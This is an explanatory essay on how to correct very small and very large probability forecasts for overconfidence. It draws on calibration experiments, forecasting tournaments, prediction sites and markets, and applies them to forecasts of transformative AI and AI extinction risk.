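# Correcting very small and very large probabilities for overconfidence, and what this means for forecasts of transformative AI

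## What it means to be overconfident about a very small or very large probability

Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are closer to 0% or 100% than events later justify. Psychologists have found it in quiz answers, estimates and predictions, and the usual advice to forecasters is to move very small and very large probabilities away from the extremes. This advice is based on cases where somebody could check the answers. It is less clear how it applies to events that have never happened, such as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

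Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years, and a colleague replies that nobody should be that sure. The colleague may well be right, but hasn't said whether the forecaster should change the number, or by how much and towards what. Raising it to either 0.2% or 20% would count as becoming less sure. The stated probability is the forecaster's original number, and the adjusted probability is the number after a correction for expected error. Any correction needs a target, such as 50% or the historical frequency of similar events, and people who agree that 0.1% is too low can still disagree about the target.

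### Probability, odds and log-odds

Forecasters use "probability" to mean a degree of belief. A forecast of 0.1% describes how strongly the forecaster expects the event given what they know, and someone with other information could reasonably give another number. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

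| Probability of the event | Probability that it does not happen | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 99% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

A probability of 1% is a hundred times as large as one of 0.01%, although less than one percentage point separates them. Among 10,000 events with a true chance of 1%, about 100 will happen; at 0.01%, about one will. An insurer covering a loss of $1 million would have to charge at least $10,000 at 1% and $100 at 0.01%. The difference is also large in log-odds. Near zero, each tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, whereas the one-point increase from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04.

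Log-odds are also a natural scale for evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Someone who starts at 50% and ends at 0.1% must have evidence that is, in total, 999 times likelier if transformative AI does not arrive within ten years than if it does. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence only about ten times likelier. So the colleague could make the complaint by asking where the forecaster started and what they have learned since. A probability of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move someone there from any other starting point.

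### Calibration and base rates

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. Calibration describes many forecasts taken together. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, a forecast of 0.1% will look terrible, but a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 0.1% to each of a thousand events should expect about one of them to happen. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

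The 30% in that example is a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened. The set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. Choosing one takes judgment, since it could be all days, only November days, or only days with falling air pressure. Some rare events have a long record. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, mentions asteroid impacts, for which data go back several million years. Transformative AI has no such record. Its reference class could be major inventions, economic revolutions, or past predictions about AI that failed, and each gives a different starting point.

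### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that researchers have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's performance, control or chance of success, as when a student who got three of ten quiz answers right believes she got five. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above other people. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people to give a range for some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Ranges that people are 90% sure contain the true value do so less than half the time.

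If the forecaster at 0.1% is making an error, it is excess certainty about a yes-or-no event, not overplacement. This error is easy to confuse with a general tendency to find events too likely or too unlikely. Suppose one group of events happens 10% of the time and another happens 90% of the time. An overconfident forecaster might give them probabilities of 1% and 99%. The log-odds are then about twice as far from zero as they should be, and the correction is to move both probabilities towards 50%. A forecaster who finds everything too likely might give 18% and 95%. The odds are then about double what they should be in both groups, and the correction is to lower both probabilities, because moving the 18% towards 50% would make it less accurate.

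If a forecast of 0.1% is too low, that forecast alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The forecaster may tend to overstate certainty on every subject, or may tend to underrate AI progress in particular. In the second case, the same person's 40% forecasts about AI would also be too low, and moving them towards 50% would only partly correct them.

Giving too narrow a range is a closely related mistake. If a forecaster is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2060 and 2110, with the remaining 10% split evenly, that leaves 5% for everything before 2060 and very little for the next ten years. A wider range would usually raise the probability for the next ten years, so the narrow range and the extreme probability can be the same mistake. But an extreme probability can also come from a wide range centred on the wrong century. The width also depends on how the researcher asks for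 the range. Moore and Healy report that some methods of questioning produce less overprecision than others, although none produced ranges that were too wide.

Moore and Healy also warn that most studies of overestimation cannot separate it from overprecision. About 74% of them asked people how sure they were of having answered a particular question correctly, often a question with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of the answer both overestimates their own performance and is overprecise. The distinction matters because overestimation tends to turn into underestimation on easy tasks, while overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimate the probability of unlikely dangers, including cancer, injury in a terrorist attack and death within the coming year. Raising those small probabilities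 to correct for overconfidence would have made them less accurate.

### Why a rule must treat both ends alike

Saying that transformative AI has a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years is the same as saying that it has a 99.9% chance of not arriving in that time. Similarly, in the absinthe question, someone who is too sure that absinthe is not a precious stone is too sure that it is a liqueur.

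This rules out correcting small probabilities while leaving large ones alone. For example, a rule that only raises probabilities below 1% to 1% would change the 0.1% for arrival to 1% but leave the 99.9% for non-arrival unchanged, so the two would add up to 100.9%. A coherent rule gives matching answers however the question is worded, so if it changes 0.1% to 1%, it also changes 99.9% to 99%. The target need not be 50%. If the target for arrival is a base rate of 5%, the target for non-arrival is 95%, and the answers still match. Arrival and non-arrival can deserve very different probabilities, but the reason has to be evidence about AI, not a special suspicion of small numbers. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years should therefore give the colleague the same explanation as the forecaster at 0.1%.

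The rule also cannot set a minimum for every probability. Suppose the minimum were 0.1%. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so the probabilities of transformative AI arriving on each of those days would add up to at least 365%, more than the possible 100%. Some very small probabilities are therefore unavoidable, and one is also appropriate for a single lottery ticket winning. The colleague needs a reason why the probability of transformative AI arriving within ten years should not be very small too.

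### Superforecasters and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Many of the disputed long-range AI forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk forecasts with the institute, the 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that answered forecasting questions for a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year, the team gave that name to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They earned it on short-run questions about topics such as foreign elections and the price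 of gold. The XPT had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They wrote out their reasons at every stage. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the closer they came.

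Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained why very small probabilities would be hard to collect. The paper called for participants to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. It also called for scoring rules that reward fine distinctions among such small probabilities, and for answer formats in which people can reliably express them. Forecasting research has little evidence in this range. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented events.

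People may give very different probabilities when asked for odds instead of percentages. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that in the tournament's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds. That is about 13.8 on the log-odds scale, twice the distance from 0.1% to 50%. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to it, but had no data on either group. Another reader suspected that very unlikely examples would anchor people more than the choice of format. The first reader thought the effect arose because 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one. If so, a forecaster who says 0.1%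 should check whether they would also stand by "1 in 1,000" before anyone corrects the number.

Rounding also distorts very small probabilities. A reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that the lowest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2030 was exactly 0, and asked whether the form had rounded it. A forecaster who literally meant 0 would be claiming infinite confidence.

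### What counts as transformative AI

The description "about as much as the industrial revolution did" is too vague to test whether AI has changed the world that much, so forecasters use narrower tests, and the probability depends heavily on the test. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports an example from a survey that followed the tournament. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that brings about a comparably profound transformation. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by the same year, defined as inflation-adjusted world economic output rising more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier full year, so that a mere recovery from a slump doesn't count. The odds for AGI are nearly four times the odds for the jump in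 output.

In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 50% chance that "advanced AI", defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist by 2060. Part of the gap between that 50% and the survey's 13% may come from the form of the question, because the tournament asked for a year and the survey asked for a probability. The questions also differ in content, since the tournament asked about capabilities and the survey about economic growth. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that new capabilities might feed quickly into growth, or that the world might adopt them gradually and under regulation, in which case output need not leap in any one year. A person can therefore expect very capable AI and still give a low probability to growth of 15% in a year. The growth question also doesn't mention AI, so a boom with some other cause would count.

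Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writing on AI risk had used the same words for anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Participants received about three pages on the meaning of "an AI-caused existential catastrophe". The forecaster and the colleague also need to define their terms, though more briefly, before they argue about overconfidence. If the forecaster has a 15% jump in world output in mind and the colleague is thinking of software that can do most office jobs, they may not disagree at all. Each condition the forecaster adds to the definition lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, so a probability of 0.1% is unremarkable if the definition has enough conditions.

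## Experiments on how often people are wrong when they are almost certain

Most of the evidence that people are overconfident comes from quizzes, because researchers can ask hundreds of questions in an afternoon and look up every answer. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments on near-certainty in 1977. Plous (1993) describes them in detail in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

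### Answers that people were sure of

In the first experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues had people answer hundreds of general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Between 15% and 30% of the answers that people marked as certain were wrong.

Perhaps some people wrote "100%" loosely, meaning only that they were very sure. The second experiment therefore asked for odds, which have no upper limit. It had more than a hundred questions, each naming two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. People said which was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. Up to odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%, they were right about as often as they claimed. Beyond that, their odds grew much faster than their accuracy. At 100 to 1 they were right 73% of the time, slightly less often than odds of 3 to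 1 imply. Between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 they were right 85% to 90% of the time, which justifies odds of only between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

Confusion about odds doesn't explain much of this overconfidence. In a repeat of the experiment, the researchers first gave a twenty-minute lecture on odds and handed out a chart that converted them into probabilities. People still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right, and at least 50 to 1 when 4 to 1 would have been right.

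| What people claimed | Wrong answers if the claim were accurate | Wrong answers in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% sure | none | 15% to 30% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% down to 0.0001% | 10% to 15% |
| 1,000 to 1, after the lecture | 0.1% | about 17% |
| 50 to 1 or longer, when betting | 2% at most | 12% |

The last row comes from a test of whether people meant the odds they gave. The researchers asked 42 people whether they would bet money on answers they had given odds of 50 to 1 or longer, and 39 agreed. Together they would have lost more than $140. In a final version, the researchers played the bets. Thirteen of 19 people accepted, and all 13 lost between $1 and $11, though the researchers didn't collect the money.

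People also miss too often when they give ranges instead of choosing between two answers. Plous cites a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips of studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right number. The review covered nearly 15,000 judgments, and the ranges missed 32% of the time instead of the expected 2%.

In the causes-of-death quiz, people were right more often when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 than when they gave 100 to 1, so the long odds carried some information, but they were far too long. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 6.9, whereas the accuracy of answers given at those odds after the lecture justified log-odds of about 1.6.

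The error rate among near-certain answers depends on the questions as well as on the people, and psychologists spent much of the 1990s arguing about how much of it was due to the questions. Each quiz question had two possible answers, so someone who misremembers a fact about leukaemia may do no better than a coin toss. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that a particular lottery ticket will lose is not wrong one time in six, even with a poor memory. The quiz results therefore don't imply that a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 0.1% chance within ten years should say 17%.

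### Hard questions and trick questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already noticed that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. When they asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, 53% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 68%. When people predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, 47% were right and the average confidence was 65%. On easier quizzes the gap shrinks, and once people get more than about 75% to 80% of the answers right, they often become underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Because of it, researchers will probably find overconfidence if they write a hard quiz, but may find underconfidence if they write an easy one.

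Quiz questions may be misleading as well as hard. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of whether New York or Rome lies farther north. The answer is Rome, but almost everyone picks New York because its winters are colder. The rule that colder cities lie farther north is right for most pairs of cities. Someone whose confidence matches how often the rule works can still look overconfident on a quiz, because quiz writers like surprising facts and so pick the exceptions.

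Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students which city was larger in every possible pair. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They got 52.9% of the general-knowledge questions right with an average confidence of 66.7%, which is the usual overconfidence. They got 71.7% of the city pairs right with an average confidence of 70.8%, so on average they were not overconfident about the cities.

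Students were still overconfident about the answers they were certain of. When they said they were 100% sure, they were wrong 27.6% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 9.2% of the time on the random pairs, which nobody had picked to mislead. The average looked so good because students were also underconfident about answers they thought were little better than guesses, and the two errors cancelled out. Trick questions therefore explain a good part of the errors at the top of the scale, but not all of them. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest faulty memory as one source of these errors. A student who seems to remember the populations of both cities has no reason to feel unsure, even if one of the figures is wrong.

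The students seem to have known that some of their certain answers would be wrong. After the quiz, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them what share of the answers in each confidence category they had got right. For answers marked 100%, the students estimated 93.0%, and the true figure across both sets was 88.8%. In a second experiment with 97 students, the instructions stressed that a probability of 80%, for example, should mean that 80% of such answers were right, but 67 of the students later estimated that fewer than 100% of their certain answers were correct. Most explained in interviews that they had been sure each time, but expected a few mistakes and didn't know where they were. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% could similarly ask how many of a thousand forecasts made with equal confidence would be wrong. An answer of ten would imply an error rate of 1%, which is inconsistent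 with 0.1%, and the students' results suggest that the 1% is likely to be more realistic.

Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students in the first experiment that earlier studies had found overconfidence, but these students were about as confident as the rest. Offering a prize for the best performance (20 marks or a bottle of champagne) made the students slightly more overconfident, possibly because some tried harder and took their effort as a reason to be more confident. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, note that attempts to train people out of such errors have had mixed results. They favour having the user of a forecast correct the probability afterwards, instead of trying to change how forecasters judge.

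The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the random city questions were easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard–easy effect could explain the whole difference. They also found that people were overconfident on questions about the population, voter turnout and education of US states, which they answered correctly between 49% and 68% of the time. Sieck (2007) concludes from their work that the choice of questions cannot fully explain overconfidence.

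Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from quizzes whose questions had two possible answers. For 95 of the results, researchers had hand-picked the questions or had not clearly described how they chose them. For the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined set. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence averaged 9 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second. Among quizzes of equal difficulty, on which people were right about 65% of the time, overconfidence averaged 10 points with hand-picked questions and 5 points with random ones.

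That comparison is evidence against the strong version of each side's view. If difficulty explained everything, the two figures would be equal, and if trick questions explained everything, the second would be close to zero. Juslin and colleagues acknowledge that the studies also differed in other ways, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much each cause contributes. The comparison also concerns average confidence in general-knowledge quizzes, so it doesn't give a separate error rate for answers given with 100% confidence, let alone at odds of a million to one.

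### How random error produces overconfidence

Some of the remaining 5 points may not come from how people reason. Juslin and colleagues point out that a scale from 50% to 100% creates a hard–easy effect on its own. People who are right only half the time cannot be underconfident, because the scale doesn't let them state less than 50%, and people who are always right cannot be overconfident. Luck adds to the effect. Suppose people who normally get 75% of answers right, and whose average confidence is 75%, happen to get 80% on one quiz and 70% on another. They will seem underconfident on the "easy" quiz and overconfident on the "hard" one, even though their ability and confidence were the same on both.

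In a set of random-question quizzes from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for each 10-point rise in the share of right answers. After corrections for the ends of the scale and for luck, it fell by about 2 points, and the margin of error included no fall at all. Juslin and colleagues also fitted almost 40,000 answers with a simple model in which people's underlying beliefs are well calibrated, but people make a random error, typically about 14 percentage points, when they turn a belief into a number. The model reproduced the data closely, including the wrong answers given with 100% confidence.

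Because of random error, the same answers can show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how a researcher groups them. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examines this effect, starting from a contradiction between two lines of research. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions in light of evidence averaged people's estimates for events with a known probability, and usually found the estimates too cautious. Those studying calibration grouped answers by their stated probability, counted how many in each group were right, and usually found overconfidence.

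A small example shows how both results can be correct. A hypothetical forecaster judges 300 events, of which 100 have a true chance of 10%, 100 have a true chance of 50% and 100 have a true chance of 90%. She only states one of those three numbers, and she picks the right one 60% of the time. Otherwise she picks a neighbouring number. When the true chance is 50%, she errs upwards as often as downwards, but when it is 10% she can only err upwards, to 50%, and when it is 90% she can only err downwards, to 50%.

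| True chance | She says 10% | She says 50% | She says 90% | Average of what she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (100 events) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 26% |
| 50% (100 events) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% (100 events) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 74% |
| **Events that happen, on average** | 16 of 80 (20%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | |

She looks underconfident in the rows, because her forecasts for events with a true chance of 10% average 26%, which is too close to 50%. She looks overconfident in the columns, because the events to which she gives 10% happen 20% of the time. Yet she has no bias towards or away from certainty. Her 10% forecasts include 60 events whose true chance is 10% and 20 to which she gave 10% by accident, and the true chance of those 20 must be higher.

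Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence in this way use the word to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain. The psychologists meant a flaw in reasoning, such as looking only for evidence that supports one's first answer, and the forecaster in the example has no such flaw. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to teach her to think better, but less to someone deciding how to use her forecast. That person knows that she said 10% but not the true chance, so the columns are the relevant part of the table, and the best adjusted probability is 20% whatever the reason for her mistakes.

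The size of the correction, however, depends on the events as well as on the forecaster. Suppose she makes slips at the same rate, but now judges 1,000 events with a true chance of 10% and only ten with a true chance of 50%. About 10.1% of the events to which she gives 10% will happen, so those forecasts need almost no correction. About 10.6% of the events to which she gives 50% will happen, because nearly all of them are 10% events that she misjudged. Those forecasts should move down towards 10%, which is close to the base rate. A critic who had learned from the first 300 events to move her forecasts towards 50% would make most of the new ones worse.

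This limits what we can learn from the quiz experiments about a forecast of transformative AI. They give good reason to expect some error in any near-certain judgment. But calculating an adjusted probability also requires knowing how common such events are among the things that forecasters call almost impossible, and a quiz with two options per question sets that rate at 50% by design.

### Why people also overestimate rare events

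In their introduction, Han and Budescu describe overconfidence as the usual finding, but they also note that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid stating probabilities close to 0% or 100%. These findings seem at first to conflict, since people who avoid the ends of the scale should give small probabilities that are too large.

Much of the conflict comes from the two ways of grouping. Studies of rare events usually start from an event whose frequency is known, such as death from a particular disease, and average people's estimates of it. An example is the 10% row in the table above, where the average estimate was 26%. Estimates of a frequency near zero can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so the average will be too high even if nobody is inclined to exaggerate. Han and Budescu call this the end-of-scale effect, following a 2014 paper by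 Jonathan Baron and colleagues. It is one reason the average of many people's forecasts may need extremizing, the opposite of the correction that a single extreme forecast needs.

The average estimate of a rare event can be too high even when the lowest individual estimates are too low. If a hundred people estimate a risk that is actually 1 in 1,000, most of them may give a higher number, while the few who say 1 in a million are too low by a factor of 1,000. Similarly, a person who usually avoids extreme probabilities can still be overconfident when they do give one.

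Random error cannot explain everything, though. Some dangers frighten people out of proportion to their frequency, so even low estimates of those dangers may be too high. Both ways of grouping the answers would then show exaggeration. To find out whether this is happening, researchers can collect many estimates of the same size about the same kind of event and count how often the event happens. They can do this for death from common diseases but not for extinction caused by AI, so nobody can use such counts to rule out that a given small estimate of that risk is already too large.

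Asking people for a very small probability may also change their answer. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about plans to follow up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect". In ordinary life, people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but they give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. On this view, someone who tells a survey that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance may be overconfident in everyday life, where they act as if it won't happen, and still give the survey too high a number. Correcting that number for overconfidence would raise it further and make it less accurate.

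### Percentages against "1 in X"

The tournament's survey of the public suggests how unstable estimates of very small probabilities can be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the probability that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up, it showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the same extinction risks by filling in the X in "1 in X".

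| Risk by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These differences are larger than any correction for overconfidence that anyone has proposed based on quizzes. AI's share of the total risk changed much less. It was two fifths when respondents gave percentages and half in the other format. These figures are based on medians, so they don't prove that individual respondents were consistent, but they suggest that the public has some view about how the risks compare and very little idea of how large they are.

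The wording may explain some of the drop. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people understand numbers, reports that a 5% risk generally seems smaller to people than a "1 in 20" risk. Percentages also make small probabilities awkward to write. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0% and 1%, while the "1 in X" format makes it as easy to write "1 in 1,000,000" as "1 in 100". Fischhoff and colleagues' subjects also gave very long odds freely once the format allowed it, but they were wrong far more often than those odds implied.

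The examples could have had just as much influence as the wording. Respondents had just seen 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million given as the chances of very unlikely events. Either figure may have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it whether or not it is relevant. The examples may also have helped people who had never thought about the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million to give a more considered answer, by showing them what events at each level look like. The survey results can't show how much of the change came from anchoring, from learning or from the wording, because the follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time.

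Separating the effect of the format from that of the examples would take at least four groups of respondents, with and without the examples in each format. A reader who discussed the survey online proposed something close to this. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning as 0.0003%. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing mostly common events, such as a die landing on five or the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the second group still gave answers of one in millions, the format would be the main cause, whereas answers of about 2% would point to the rare examples.

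The survey also doesn't show which answer is nearer the truth. The format may have made the first answer, 2%, too high. The examples gave people a better sense of scale, but they may also have made the second answer, 1 in 30 million, too low. That answer puts extinction caused by AI at a third of the chance that a random newborn becomes president, and respondents probably didn't have evidence for a claim that strong.

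The tournament's follow-up plans include finding and testing better ways to ask for low probabilities, and an institute employee said in the same online discussion that such a project was under way. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a risk in more than one format, and suggests that "1 in X" may work better than percentages below 1%. The format also affects any later correction for overconfidence, because a formula would barely change an answer of 2% but might make an answer of 1 in 30 million many times larger.

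## Track records near 0% and 100%, and how small a probability they can test

Tournaments, prediction websites and betting markets provide better evidence about near-certain forecasts than quizzes do, because their forecasts concern real events and anyone can count the mistakes after the deadline.

### Tournament forecasters and website users

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the Good Judgment Project, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world affairs. It measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability they gave to the outcome they thought most likely, so a 3% forecast on a yes-or-no question counts as 97% confidence that the event won't happen. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a much smaller gap than in most quizzes.

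Near the top of the scale they did worse. People claimed to be certain in 7.8% of the forecasts, or roughly 38,600, and were wrong 16% of the time, compared with 10% for forecasts made with 95% confidence. The errors were most common when people made extreme forecasts early in a question's life, with months of news still to come. Moore and colleagues compare this to a batter swinging for a home run. Anyone who is certain today about AI in ten years' time is also making an extreme forecast early.

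An hour of training helped more than the warnings that Gigerenzer and colleagues gave their students. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probability and overconfidence, and some to online teams of about 15 people. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points among untrained people working alone, 2.0 points among trained people working alone, and 0.7 points among trained people in teams. But training didn't eliminate the worst mistakes, because accuracy still dropped at confidence levels near 100% in all four groups.

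The 16% error rate also depends on the choice of questions. The intelligence research agency behind the tournament left out questions it considered too easy, meaning those with a chance below 10% or above 90%. So a forecaster who was certain about a remaining question was disagreeing with the people who had picked it.

Practice seems to matter a lot on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions about anything. Charles Dillon, writing for Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 of its users. He measured a group's overconfidence by how far its predictions should have moved towards 50% to minimise their squared error. A value of 100% means the group would have done better by saying 50% every time.

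| Predictions made by the user | Users | Predictions between 0% and 10% | Predictions between 90% and 100% | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 64 | 69 | 47.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 545 | 186 | 116 | 38.8% |
| 5 to 10 | 258 | 255 | 156 | 31.2% |
| 11 to 25 | 182 | 502 | 242 | 22.2% |
| 26 to 100 | 170 | 1,455 | 608 | 11.2% |
| More than 100 | 76 | 5,590 | 1,789 | 5.6% |

When users with fewer than five predictions gave an event an 80% to 90% chance, it happened only 50% to 60% of the time, but this is based on just 95 predictions. A near-certain forecast from someone without a track record should therefore be corrected more than the same forecast from a regular user.

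It is less clear that practice made the regular users better. Those with more than 100 predictions were overconfident by 7.0% on their first 50 and 7.9% on their last 50. Their later questions may have been harder, since everyone else's overconfidence on the same questions rose from 9.5% to 13.4%. Careful people may also be more likely to keep using the site.

On PredictionBook, events more than a year away happened less often than users predicted across almost the whole probability scale, so the small probabilities were too high as well as the large ones. This is a tendency to overestimate how likely events are, rather than overconfidence, which would make the small probabilities too low. Dillon suggests that users neglect base rates, because they hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

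Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* describes a similar difference on another forecasting site. On the first 48 questions to resolve, the site's better predictors were well calibrated at low probabilities but gave likely events too high a probability. One possible reason is that a likely event can fail to happen in many ways that are easy to overlook, whereas an unlikely event can usually happen in only a few ways. If so, a forecaster who is 99% sure that transformative AI will arrive by some date has more reason to worry about overconfidence than one who gives it 1%. But the evidence is thin, with only 48 questions from one site and a small number of long-range predictions from the other. For events more than five years away, Dillon's calibration chart has 337 predictions between 0% and 10% and only 66 between 90% and 100%.

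### Analysts and markets that were too cautious

Professional intelligence analysts made the opposite error and hedged too much. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from internal reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts chose from nine probabilities, the lowest of which were 0%, 10% and 25%. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The best-fitting correction turned 10% forecasts into about 0.8% and 90% forecasts into about 99.2%.

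The analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual hard–easy effect, so easy questions don't seem to explain their underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made them cautious. Analysts have to defend each forecast to managers and officials, who remember the failures, while tournament players risk only a place on a leaderboard. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found underconfidence across 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely".

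The main weakness of the first study is that the researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to judge whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes also advise other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without first checking their own record. If officials have already learned to read "10%" as "almost no chance", changing the number to 1% would make the same correction twice.

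Prediction markets are also too cautious, at least if one reads their prices as probabilities. On Kalshi, an American market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds to a chance of about 5%. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Of these, 106,209 were between 1 and 10 cents, and people who bought at those prices lost more than 60% of their money on average. Fees add at most about 7% to the cost of such contracts, so most of the loss came from the events happening far less often than the prices implied.

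Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, after racing bettors who pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the contracts that pay out on "yes". It implies that events priced at 5 cents happen about 3.4% of the time, and events priced at 95 cents about 96.5% of the time. The line fits badly at 1 cent, where it implies a negative probability. The bias appeared in every year and in markets of every size, but it was weaker in 2025.

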